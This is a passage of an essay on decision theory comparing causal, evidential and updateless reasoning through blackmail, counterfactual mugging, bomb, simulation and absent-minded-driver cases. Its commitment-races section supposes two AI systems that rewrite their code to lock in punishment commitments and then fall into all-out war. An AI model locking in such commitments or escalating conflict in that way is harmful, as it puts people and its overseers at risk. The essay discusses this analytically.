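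A system that reasons causally may not rewrite itself to refuse, even though that would seem best, because it regards this forecast, like the 6 a.m. predictor's, as beyond its influence. If it is sure that the forecast will be "pays", it expects the virus to arrive anyway, and a rewritten system would then lose $150 million instead of $100 million. According to the paper, it might pay as much as $49 million to prevent the change. Comparing whole policies by their causal effects doesn't help, for the same reason as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. To refuse, the system has to accept FDT's claim that the copy's choice would vary with its own.

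### The termite letter

CDT and EDT agents behave alike in ordinary blackmail but differently in a problem called XOR blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a letter asking for it. He sends the letter only if she has termites or would pay, but not both (an "exclusive or", or XOR). The letter explains this rule.

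| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Suppose she receives the letter and follows EDT. Given the letter, if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays.

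Both of those conditional statements are true, but paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Let *t* be the probability that it does. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of *t* × $1,000,000. A policy of paying costs the same amount plus (1 − *t*) × $1,000, because a homeowner who would pay receives a letter whenever her house has no termites. Paying is therefore the worse policy unless termites are certain.

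Homeowners who would pay lose more overall than those who would refuse, even though paying seems to work very well if we look only at people who receive letters. Suppose 1% of houses have termites, and take 1,000 homeowners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse. Of those who would pay, 990 receive the letter and lose $1,000 each. The other ten have termites and lose $1,000,000 each, but the predictor sends them no letter. Of those who would refuse, only the ten with termites receive the letter, and they lose $1,000,000 each. In total, the group that would pay loses $10,990,000 and the group that would refuse loses $10,000,000.

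*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an earlier version of this problem, in which an AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a blackmailer demands $100 million. A policy of refusing costs $0.6 million on average, while a policy of paying costs $100.2 million.

The standard EDT reply to cases like the kitten and the parasite is that a person who notices she wants to pet the kitten already has the evidence that she may be infected, so she learns nothing more by petting it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this reply doesn't help in the blackmail case. The homeowner can know her inclinations perfectly and still pay, because the predictor's rule connects her payment with the absence of termites, and no feeling she could notice beforehand makes that connection redundant.

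A CDT agent refuses. The letter may change how likely it thinks termites are, but paying would leave it $1,000 poorer either way. An updateless agent also refuses, even if it reasons evidentially, because its policy gives it no evidence about termites. XOR blackmail is therefore an argument against combining EDT with updating, and a situation-based theorist who judges acts by their effects can accept that argument. Unlike a victim of ordinary blackmail, such as Stormy's, the homeowner can't prevent a loss by paying, so no rate of error would make paying the better policy.

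### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

A mugger who stops whoever comes round the corner doesn't predict how his victims will respond. People who would refuse meet him as often as people who would pay, so *p* equals *q*, and the condition for refusing reduces to *L* < *D*. An updateless agent should therefore pay if the demand is smaller than the harm, just as a situation-based agent would.

An agent often won't know what kind of blackmailer it might meet. Suppose most blackmailers predict perfectly and threaten only people who would pay, but a share *u* threaten everybody. Then *p* is 1 and *q* is *u*, so refusing is the better policy only if *u* is less than *D*/*L*. With a demand of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000,000, paying is the better policy if more than one blackmailer in a thousand threatens everybody.

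Below that share, refusing is the best policy, but it can be hard to carry out. A refuser who receives a threat can infer that the blackmailer is indiscriminate, since one who predicts her response would have left her alone. She may then be tempted to pay, because refusing did nothing to keep this blackmailer away. But if she reasons this way about every threat, she will always pay, and the blackmailers who predict will foresee this. She can make an exception only if she has some other sign that a threat is indiscriminate, such as a ransom note that went to every address on a mailing list. A clever blackmailer might respond by faking the sign or by actually threatening everyone.

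### When the blackmailer has a policy too

A July 2026 post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, treats the predictor as a second player with her own aims and something to lose. In its main example, criminals can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, the criminals have wasted their work and risk attracting the police, so they predict its response before attacking. As in MacAskill's bomb example, the prediction is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. If the criminals wrongly predict that the company will pay, a company whose policy is to refuse loses its data to save $100.

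The post describes that loss as one the agent accepts to follow a winning policy. Game theorists are used to strategies that accept a loss in one branch of a game in exchange for gains in others. According to the post, critics judge the agent's choice within that branch, while defenders judge the whole policy. The post expresses doubt that the meaning of "rational" can settle which side is correct.

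This comparison makes refusing easier to understand, but it assumes that the criminals take the company's policy as given and choose their best response to it, so the company in effect moves first. The criminals could instead decide to attack regardless of what they predicted the company would do, and leave the company to adapt. The possible results in the case of the researcher and her virus are as follows.

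| | The system refuses | The system pays |
|---|---|---|
| She releases the virus only if she expects payment | Nobody loses anything | She takes $100 million from the system |
| She releases it whatever she expects | Each loses at least $150 million | She takes $100 million from the system |

If the system's policy is fixed, the researcher never gains by choosing the second row, which helps her only if the system learns of her choice and gives in. Refusing no matter what she does has the same weakness, because it helps the system only if she learns of it and holds back. Each side would therefore like to settle its policy first and let the other respond.

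*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a commitment race among agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents threaten others whenever they expect it to work, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. A familiar example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

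Whether an agent is "first" here depends on what it knows when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that already knows about the other's commitment is late, so learning about an opponent can be a disadvantage. Kokotajlo thinks this pushes agents to commit before they have thought carefully. He imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lead them into all-out war. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it is a way of entering the race rather than avoiding it.

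The race also complicates the advice to pay indiscriminate blackmailers. An ordinary mugger threatens everybody because he can't tell his victims apart, but a strategic blackmailer may do so because she expects people to give in to blackmailers who can't be deterred. Paying her then encourages others like her, which refusing was supposed to prevent. An updateless agent can account for this effect if it knows how blackmailers choose their policies. But if it refuses a blackmailer who committed without considering what it would do, it suffers the full loss. The condition comparing *qL* with *pD* still holds, but *p* and *q* now depend on how each side expects the other to reason.

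*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains why agents who can cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma may still be unable to avoid this race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. In a bargaining problem, there are several outcomes that neither player can improve on without hurting the other, and the players may disagree about which to aim for. A promise to cooperate if the other does is little use until they agree on what counts as cooperating.

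One response is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose that two players have $10 to divide, that an even split is fair, and that one of them demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. If the other player accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the demand brings in slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. The same approach works against the researcher with the virus if she cares only about her average winnings. She gains $100 million if the system pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so if it pays with a probability just under 60%, she can expect to lose money by releasing the virus. If she releases it anyway, the system loses about $120 million on average, less than the $150 million it would lose by always refusing. However, the policy deters only a researcher who predicts the system's odds and acts on them. If she has already committed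 to releasing the virus, the system would do better to pay the $100 million.

Nobody has shown that such methods solve the general problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can escape the other side's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is only that, if the two sides' commitments conflict slightly, the solution might still stop the conflict from growing into a disaster.

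### An agent that wants revenge

Schwarz has another way to produce agents that refuse blackmail, which is to change what they want. Suppose Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit. When the threat arrives, he prefers to refuse, even if he follows CDT and considers only the options still open to him. If Stormy can predict this, she leaves him alone.

We can work out how strong his wish for revenge has to be. If revenge is worth *v* to him, refusing costs *L* − *v* and paying costs *D*, so he refuses when *v* is greater than *L* − *D*. To refuse the $1 demand, he has to value revenge at more than $999,999. To refuse the researcher's demand, an agent that expects to lose exactly $150 million has to value revenge at more than $50 million. A vengeful agent therefore refuses every demand above *L* − *v*, while an updateless agent refuses every demand above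 *qL*/*p*. The two limits are the same when

*v* = *L* × (1 − *q*/*p*)

If blackmailers rarely threaten refusers, the agent must value revenge almost as much as whatever it stands to lose. An agent that valued revenge exactly that much would respond to these blackmailers as an updateless agent does.

Schwarz points out that situations resembling blackmail have arguably been common in our evolutionary history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured agents that refuse. It could have done so by giving them pride and anger instead of a new way of making decisions. He cites Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller accounts. Similarly, if each twin in the twin prisoner's dilemma cares about the other's prison sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse for her and sometimes better.

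But a desire for revenge can also make a proud man refuse the mugger, who would have stopped him whatever his character. An updateless agent would hand over its wallet. To act more like the updateless agent, the man would have to get angry only with people who threatened him because they expected him to pay. If the blackmailer is vengeful too, she may carry out her threat even though it hurts her, and the two are then like drivers who have both thrown away their steering wheels. People also can't acquire such feelings at will. Kokotajlo notes that Inigo Montoya, the avenger in *The Princess Bride*, needed the murder of his father to give him a lifelong commitment, while an AI system might only need to change its code.

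Schwarz's proposal is also partly a concession to the updateless view. He says that to make an agent succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others. A designer deciding whether to include a vengeful streak would have to count both the threats it prevents and the losses it causes, and so would compare *qL* with *pD*. Schwarz also allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in our world if they followed FDT. Like MacAskill, he can still call such an agent's acts irrational.

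An updateless theorist can reply that giving Donald a love of revenge changes the problem instead of solving it. The original Donald, who cares only about his own losses, still has to decide whether to pay, and Schwarz advises him to pay the dollar.

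## Paying for gains in possibilities that did not happen

An agent with a policy of refusing blackmail gains nothing by refusing once it has been threatened. The policy benefits the agent only when the blackmailer leaves it alone. Defenders of the updateless view illustrate this with a simpler example, in which a coin toss decides whether the agent ends up in the case where its policy benefits it.

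### A bet the agent has already lost

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a predictor called Omega, who never lies and can work out what anyone would do in any situation. Omega tells an agent that she tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and she asks the agent for $100. She explains that if the coin had landed heads, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would give her $100 after tails.

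Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract that would fine it for refusing. It will never meet Omega again. The coin lands tails in practically every branch of the quantum multiverse, if there is one, so no real counterpart of the agent collects the $10,000 elsewhere. The idea is slightly older than the post. One reader pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case of Korff's in 2007.

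Omega doesn't have to be perfect. If she reads the agent correctly with probability *p*, the two policies are worth

Paying: ½ × *p* × $10,000 − ½ × $100

Refusing: ½ × (1 − *p*) × $10,000

Paying is the better policy if *p* is above 50.5%. The threshold rises as the prize shrinks, and with a prize of $101 it is about 99.5%.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, a UDT agent pays, while CDT and EDT agents refuse. They refuse for the same reasons they wouldn't pay the driver once in town. The entry adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if Omega keeps coming back with new tosses, because paying now improves the chance of winning the next round. A CDT agent could pay for that reason too, since the benefit would lie in its future.

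Readers of Nesov's post objected that there could just as well be a "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent is going to meet one of the two, then with these sums paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't rule out No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up, because it compares policies by the probabilities it had before meeting either. To favor paying, it must have thought beforehand that Omegas were at least twice as likely as No-megas, and few people have an opinion about that. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the general point in *Embedded Agency* that UDT only makes sense if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation.

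### Gains that reach the chooser and gains that don't

Demski calls updateless reasoning "all-upside" if the gain goes to the agent in the very situation where it is choosing. He calls it "mixed-upside" if the gain goes to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes in, as happens when the agent pays Omega.

His example of the all-upside kind is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out her forecast by simulating her. If it does this first and treats the forecast as fixed, it will take both boxes whatever the forecast is. A predictor who understands this leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that chooses its policy before working out the forecast can take only the opaque box and get the million, without giving anything up for the sake of some other possible agent.

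Demski thinks one can build a decision theory that handles the all-upside cases but not the mixed ones, though he doubts that any natural theory would do the reverse. He also considers the argument for paying Omega more subjective, because it depends entirely on the agent's prior. He finds it plausible that an agent should have separate mechanisms for the two kinds of problem, with weaker guarantees for the mixed kind.

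The full transparent box and the hitchhiker who has reached town are harder to classify. The first agent already has the million and the second has already been rescued, so giving up $1,000 now gains them nothing. If an all-upside case is one where the agent can still expect to gain when it chooses, then neither of these cases is all-upside, just as the mugging isn't. Someone who accepts only all-upside reasoning in that sense will take both transparent boxes.

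To leave the thousand and still refuse Omega, an agent needs a different rule. It could update only on facts whose probability doesn't depend on its policy, so it would update on the result of a coin toss but not on what a predictor has put in a box. This agent leaves the thousand and pays the driver, because its policy affected whether it would find a full box or get a lift. After tails it keeps its $100, because its policy had no effect on the coin. The rule has problems when someone combines two muggings.

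### Two muggings at once

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Leong devised, Omega tosses a fair coin, announces the result and asks the agent for $100 either way. After heads, she then gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid after tails. After tails, she gives it $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid after heads. The agent has four possible policies, which are to pay after both results, only after heads, only after tails, or after neither.

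| After heads | After tails | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay | Refuse | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | Pay | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 |

An agent that follows the compromise rule updates on the coin. After heads, it compares the four policies only by what they bring in when the coin lands heads. The best is to refuse after heads and pay after tails, so it refuses. After tails, it reasons the same way and also refuses. It therefore gets nothing however the coin lands, while an agent that always pays gets $9,900 either way.

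In one respect this is a better argument for the updateless view than the original mugging. Paying Omega in the original is a gamble, and a very cautious person might have turned it down even before the toss. Here the agent compares two certain amounts, so the argument doesn't rely on averaging over outcomes.

But an agent can pay here and still refuse in the original problem. Critics of Leong's argument point out that an agent that sees heads is probably much like the agent it would have been after tails. If it treats its choice as evidence about that other choice, paying is also evidence that it will receive the $10,000. An EDT agent that has updated on heads will pay if paying raises its probability that it would also have paid after tails by more than one percentage point. It cares only about its own winnings in the world it is in. This reasoning gives it no reason to pay in the original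 mugging, because there is no money to receive after tails.

Leong accepts that paying in his problem doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original, but he still thinks it counts against the principle that an agent should consider only the branches consistent with what it knows. To weaken the critics' reply, he suggests asking for $200 after tails, so that the agent can't infer from symmetry alone that it would make the same choice both times. Always paying then brings in $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. An EDT agent might still regard the two choices as related, though, and even a weak relation would be enough for it to pay. The agents certain to end up with nothing are those that update on the coin and also treat the two choices as independent, as a CDT agent does.

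### Hiding a low card

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob loses *p*² if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. They play once. Bob is in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks, so the game doesn't need a machine that reads minds.

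Suppose the card is low. If Alice shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob knows that she hides every card, he says ½ and she loses 25 cents. So it seems she should show it.

But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high. When she draws a high one, he says 1 and she loses a dollar. She loses 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. When Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents to save 75 cents in a case she can see hasn't come up, much as the agent pays $100 after tails.

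Hiding every card works only if Bob knows Alice fairly well. Suppose he is always certain whether she shows low cards, but is sometimes wrong. If he wrongly thinks she shows them, he says 1 whenever he sees no card, and she loses a dollar whether her card is high or low. On these assumptions, hiding every card is the better policy only if Bob is right about her more than seven times in nine.

A reader of MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a legal example of the same kind. An innocent suspect does best by saying she is innocent. But if she stays silent only when she is guilty, her silence amounts to a confession, so she has to stay silent when she is innocent too if she wants to be able to do it without giving herself away. Most people who adopt such a policy can justify it by its later benefits because they expect to face further questions, but Alice can't because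 she plays only once.

### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's bomb case, mentioned earlier, is an extreme example of the harm that following a policy can do. The agent can pay $100 for the right-hand box or take the left-hand one for free. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* adds that the predictor died long ago and left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box and so put a bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent will take the left box and burn to death. He finds this far more implausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT, and it violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs.

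MacAskill says the predictor made her forecast by simulating the agent, but he doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw in the left box. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that the answer depends on this detail. The table compares two policies under three ways of completing the story.

| What the predictor forecasts | Take the left box whatever is in it | Take the left box if it is empty, the right if there is a bomb |
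|---|---|---|
| What the agent does on seeing an empty box | Dies once in a trillion trillion times | Almost always pays nothing |
| What the agent does on seeing a bomb | Dies once in a trillion trillion times | Almost always pays $100 |
| What the agent will in fact do | Dies once in a trillion trillion times | Pays nothing or $100, depending on the predictor |

If the predictor's simulation showed the agent an empty box, an agent that would take the empty box loses nothing by also being disposed to avoid a box with a bomb in it. If it does see a bomb, it knows that the predictor made a mistake and that its response to the bomb had no influence on her prediction. An updateless agent would therefore pay the $100 to avoid the bomb, as everybody else would.

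The third way of completing the story doesn't determine a result for the more careful policy. If the predictor forecasts "right", she plants a bomb and the agent takes the right box. If she forecasts "left", she plants nothing and the agent takes the left box. A sensible agent therefore makes every forecast true, unlike the contrary agent with the transparent boxes, who could make every forecast false. Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor who reveals her forecast can control such an agent by choosing which forecast to announce, but the agent chooses how it would respond to each forecast.

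The two views clearly conflict only if the predictor forecasts what the agent does on seeing a bomb. (If the predictor uses a simulation that also sees a bomb, the agent has to consider that it might be the simulation, which is a separate matter.) The July 2026 proposal for a theory of commitment restates the problem this way. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the left-hand box, without necessarily simulating anyone. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, which replaces the $100 charge.

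With the wording fixed, and keeping the $100, we can work out when an updateless agent would pay. Write *V* for the value of the agent's life in dollars and *e* for the predictor's error rate. The policy of always taking the left box costs *e* × *V* on average. The policy of taking the right box on seeing a bomb costs (1 − *e*) × $100. Paying is therefore the better policy if

*V* > $100 × (1 − *e*) / *e*

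With an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, the agent should take the bomb on the updateless view unless it values its life at more than about $10²⁶. That is a hundred trillion trillion dollars, or roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year.

The updateless agent burns only because MacAskill has made the chance of burning so small. If the agent values its life at $10 million, paying is the better policy once the predictor errs more than about once in 100,000 predictions. If she is right 99% of the time, like the predictor with the transparent boxes, the agent should pay as long as its life is worth more than $9,900 to it.

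One reader of MacAskill's critique suspects that people reject the updateless answer partly because they reason badly about tiny chances. Most would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they take much larger risks for less. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Always taking the left box is then the better policy if the predictor errs less than one time in eleven. This version is easier to think about calmly, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, because an agent that accepts a $1,000 fine when it could have paid $100 still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

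### How an agent comes to face the bomb

Demski's main reply, in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is that every decision problem should come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". To compare two ways of choosing, we should send agents of both kinds through the construction and see how they do on average.

Suppose we send a trillion trillion agents of each kind through the construction for the restated bomb problem. We should expect one of the agents whose policy is to take the left box to find a bomb and die, while the rest keep their $100. Of those who would pay on seeing a bomb, nearly all find one and pay. Demski objects that MacAskill describes the problem from the position of an agent that has already updated. The error rate in MacAskill's own description implies that things could have gone otherwise, so Demski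 thinks it is legitimate to count the other outcomes.

An updateless agent can therefore respond differently to two scenes that look the same. If a madman has put a bomb in every left-hand box without predicting anything, every agent finds a bomb whatever its policy, so the updateless agent pays its $100. A CDT or EDT agent that is certain what each box will do to it treats the two scenes as the same problem. Some scenes are also impossible for some agents. If the predictor never erred, an agent that always takes the left box could never face a bomb there.

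Demski's demand is useful even to people who disagree with him, because the original bomb problem leaves its construction incomplete, and the three ways of completing it don't all lead to the same conflict. Once the construction is complete, MacAskill can agree with Demski about every average and still ask what the one unlucky agent should do. The construction determines how rare such agents are, but it settles what they should do only if agents ought to follow the policy that does best over the whole construction, which MacAskill denies.

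Vaniver, who also commented on the critique, compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But like Demski's losing gambler, the passengers have no decision left to make once the plane is falling. If one of them found a parachute under her seat, the fact that boarding had been a good idea would give her no reason to leave it there. An updateless agent would use the parachute too, unless the airline had somehow set its fares by predicting that she wouldn't. The comparison shows that a good policy can end badly, which MacAskill can accept.

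### Whether ruled-out possibilities still count

Vaniver gives another, more relevant example, in which a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin and stakes two dollars for each dollar of the agent's. An agent that calls the toss correctly can demand its winnings, and one that calls it wrongly can either pay or back out without further consequences. The predictor pays a winning agent only if she predicts that it would have paid after losing. If the agent stakes $100, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $200 − ½ × $100 = $50. A policy of backing out is worth nothing, because the predictor never pays an agent that would back out.

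This gives the losing gambler a real choice, which he lacked in Demski's comparison. A situation-based theorist says that he should back out, because the bet is over and his money can no longer buy him anything. That sounds dishonourable, but people who pay their gambling debts usually have other reasons to do so: they gave their word, they want to bet again, or they fear the other party. Unlike the agent who meets Omega, Vaniver's gambler agreed to the bet before the toss.

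Insurance seems to offer a more respectable comparison. Nobody thinks that a woman wasted her money on fire insurance because her house didn't burn down. But she paid the premium while it still might have, and if she had known that there would be no fire, she would have kept her money. To make her case resemble the mugging, suppose that the insurer collects $2,000 at the end of any year without a fire, and covers only people it correctly predicts will pay. If her house is worth $300,000 and has a 1% chance of burning down, the policy of paying is worth

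0.01 × $300,000 − 0.99 × $2,000 = $1,020

On 31 December the house is still standing, and the bill arrives.

Most people would say that she should pay, because she agreed to and because she has had a year's cover. The mugging involves no agreement, but it does have a counterpart to the cover. Before the toss, an agent that would pay Omega had an even chance of $10,000, and an agent that would refuse had no chance. A paying agent could therefore say that it is paying for something it has used up, much as the mother who tossed a coin for her children's treat could say that Benjamin had had his chance. But unlike the mother, an agent that wants only money doesn't care about fairness, and it can't lose the chance it has already had by refusing to pay now.

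A reader of Nesov's post gives a more everyday case. Only two tickets remain in a $10,000 lottery, and one of them must win. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several people replied that you owe it to him. Others answered that Bob is a friend whose future favours are worth having, and that the story doesn't make your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him. If Bob would have handed over the $10,000 in any case, a policy of repaying him gains you nothing, and an updateless agent that cared only about money and would never see him again would keep its $100. So people who think you should repay Bob are probably responding to his kindness, which is compatible with either view.

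These comparisons are all appealing partly because they involve promises, fairness or gratitude. Another approach is to reinterpret updating itself. Normally we say that an agent that sees tails has learned that the coin didn't land heads. We could instead say that it has stopped caring about what happens in worlds where the coin landed heads. On this reading, an agent that updates fully doesn't care about those worlds at all, while one that refuses to update cares about them as much as before.

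There are many positions between these two. Suppose that after tails, the agent gives gains in the heads world a weight of *w* and gains in its own world a weight of 1. It pays Omega if *w* × $10,000 is more than $100, so a weight above 1% is enough. If the prize is only $101, the weight must be above about 99%. An agent that cared half as much about the other world would therefore pay in the standard problem but refuse when the prize is $101. In the bomb problem, almost any concern for the other worlds leads to the same choice as full concern. If the agent values its life at $10 million, it will take the bomb if it gives worlds without one a weight of more than about one in ten billion billion, because those worlds were so much more probable.

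On this reading, the two sides may just value different things. An agent that cares only about the world it is in seems consistent, and it is hard to see what could make its values irrational. Leong's problem shows that such an agent may lose money if it also reasons causally, but that gives it no reason to care about other worlds in the original mugging. Caring about them would also be strange, because Nesov stipulates that nobody anywhere receives the $10,000, so an agent that pays isn't being generous to anyone.

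Updateless theorists can reply that they aren't asking the agent to be generous, since it still wants money, as it did before the toss. If updating changes what an agent cares about, an agent that updates can expect its values to change whenever it learns something, and it will want to prevent this. Before the toss, the agent facing Omega would have spent up to $4,950 to make sure it would later pay.

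Ordinary learning doesn't usually change what someone wants to do in a case she has already considered. Someone who finds the grocery shop closed will go home, just as she would have said before she set out. But an agent that would have wanted, before the coin toss, to pay after tails, and then refuses after tails, has changed its mind about a case it had already considered. Updateless theorists see this as a fault, because the agent has learned nothing that its policy didn't already allow for.

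The situation-based theorist answers that the agent has no reason to pay once it learns that the coin landed tails. It wanted to be someone who would pay because that might bring it $10,000. Paying can no longer do that, and it would serve no other purpose the agent has.

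## Whether the chooser might be the predictor's simulation

That answer assumes the agent knows that the coin landed tails and that its own money is at stake. It may not know this if the predictor works by simulating the agent to see what it does. An agent looking at a full box could be the real person or the simulation, looking at a simulated box. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. A CDT agent might therefore have a reason to leave the thousand even though it updates on everything it sees.

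Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006. They begin with the case where the box is opaque. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Taking one box costs it $1,000 if it is real and brings the real person $1,000,000 if it is the simulation. On average, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both.

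The figures for the transparent boxes are slightly different. Suppose the agent expects to leave the thousand on seeing a full box, and again has a credence of one half. If it is real, taking both boxes gains it $1,000. If it is the simulation, taking both boxes leads the predictor to leave the real box empty, so the real person goes home with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000:

½ × $1,000 − ½ × $999,000 = −$499,000

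The agent should therefore leave the thousand. A credence of just over one in a thousand that it is the simulation would be enough.

An agent that expects to take both boxes has a reason to change its plan. If the simulation is perfect, this plan means the real person will never see a full box, so an agent that sees one can infer that it is the simulation. Leaving the thousand would then make the real person $1,000,000 richer.

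The argument assumes that the predictor simulates the agent, that the simulation sees exactly what the person would see (otherwise the agent could tell which it was), and that the simulation cares about the real person's money, although it will never spend any itself. If all three assumptions hold, leaving the thousand doesn't violate MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, because the agent isn't certain what its act will bring about.

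### The absent-minded driver

A self-locating belief is a belief about which of several places in the world one occupies. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced an example of how such beliefs affect choices. A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same, and at the second he won't remember passing the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and never leaving is worth 1.

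Since he can't tell the exits apart, his plan has to be the same for both. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, the plan is worth

4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

His expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when *p* is 2/3. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he does best to choose at random with that probability.

Now he reaches an exit. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) separates two things he needs to evaluate his options: a way of forming beliefs about which exit this is, and a view about whether his choice here also settles what he does at the other exit.

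On his plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. If he divides his credence in proportion to these expected visits, his credence that this is the first exit is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he also assumes that his choice affects only this exit, and that he will follow the plan at any other. Continuing past the first exit is then worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, so his options are worth

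Leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continuing: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had claimed that planning and acting conflict here. They do conflict if the driver keeps his credence of 3/5 but treats his choice as fixing what he does at both exits. He would then want to continue with probability 1/3, a policy worth only 1. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), reply that the considerations differ between planning and acting but are not inconsistent. On their view, the driver controls only what he does at the exit he has reached. *The Forgetful Passenger* summarizes their result as showing that the decision that is best at the planning stage is also best at the time of action.

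But the plan is only tied for best, because by the driver's calculation at the exit, simply leaving would be just as good. CDT therefore permits him to follow the plan but gives him no reason to prefer it.

The result also depends on how he forms his beliefs, a method called thirding after one answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. A thirder thinks that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because only a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. A halfer thinks it should stay at 1/2, because she was certain to wake up either way.

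A halfer driver would assume that a third of trips end at the first exit and split the remaining two-thirds evenly between the exits, giving him a credence of 2/3 that this is the first exit. Continuing would be worth about 1.67 and exiting about 1.33, so he would abandon the plan and continue.

### Which policies CDT can accept

The agent with the full box resembles the driver because it may face the same scene at two points, and what it does at one affects what happens at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that CDT with thirding always permits the best policy if nothing depends on the agent's policy except its own choices and those of exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this result extends to predictors and twins that are not exact copies.

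An imperfect predictor can be easy to include. For example, a predictor who is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, decide at random whether to fill the opaque box after heads, and simulate the agent after tails. If the agent is a thirder, its credence that it is the simulation is then 1/3, and the expected value of taking one box is about $332,667 higher than that of taking both. The policy of taking one box is also better, with an expected value of $750,000 against $251,000 for the policy of taking both.

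More generally, suppose that part of the world behaves as though it sampled the agent's choice a fixed number of times and acted on the results. Cooper and colleagues prove that thirding over those imaginary samples makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. By "best policy" they mean the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent having it, which is the evidential reading. They then drop the samples and require only that this part of the world depend smoothly on the agent's probabilities, meaning that the dependence has a well-defined rate of change. In this version, which they call generalised generalised thirding, the agent weights its credence in being at some point in the world by how strongly events there respond to its policy.

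Under these conditions, CDT accepts a policy π exactly when

∂EU(π) / ∂π(*a*) ≤ 0 for every act *a*

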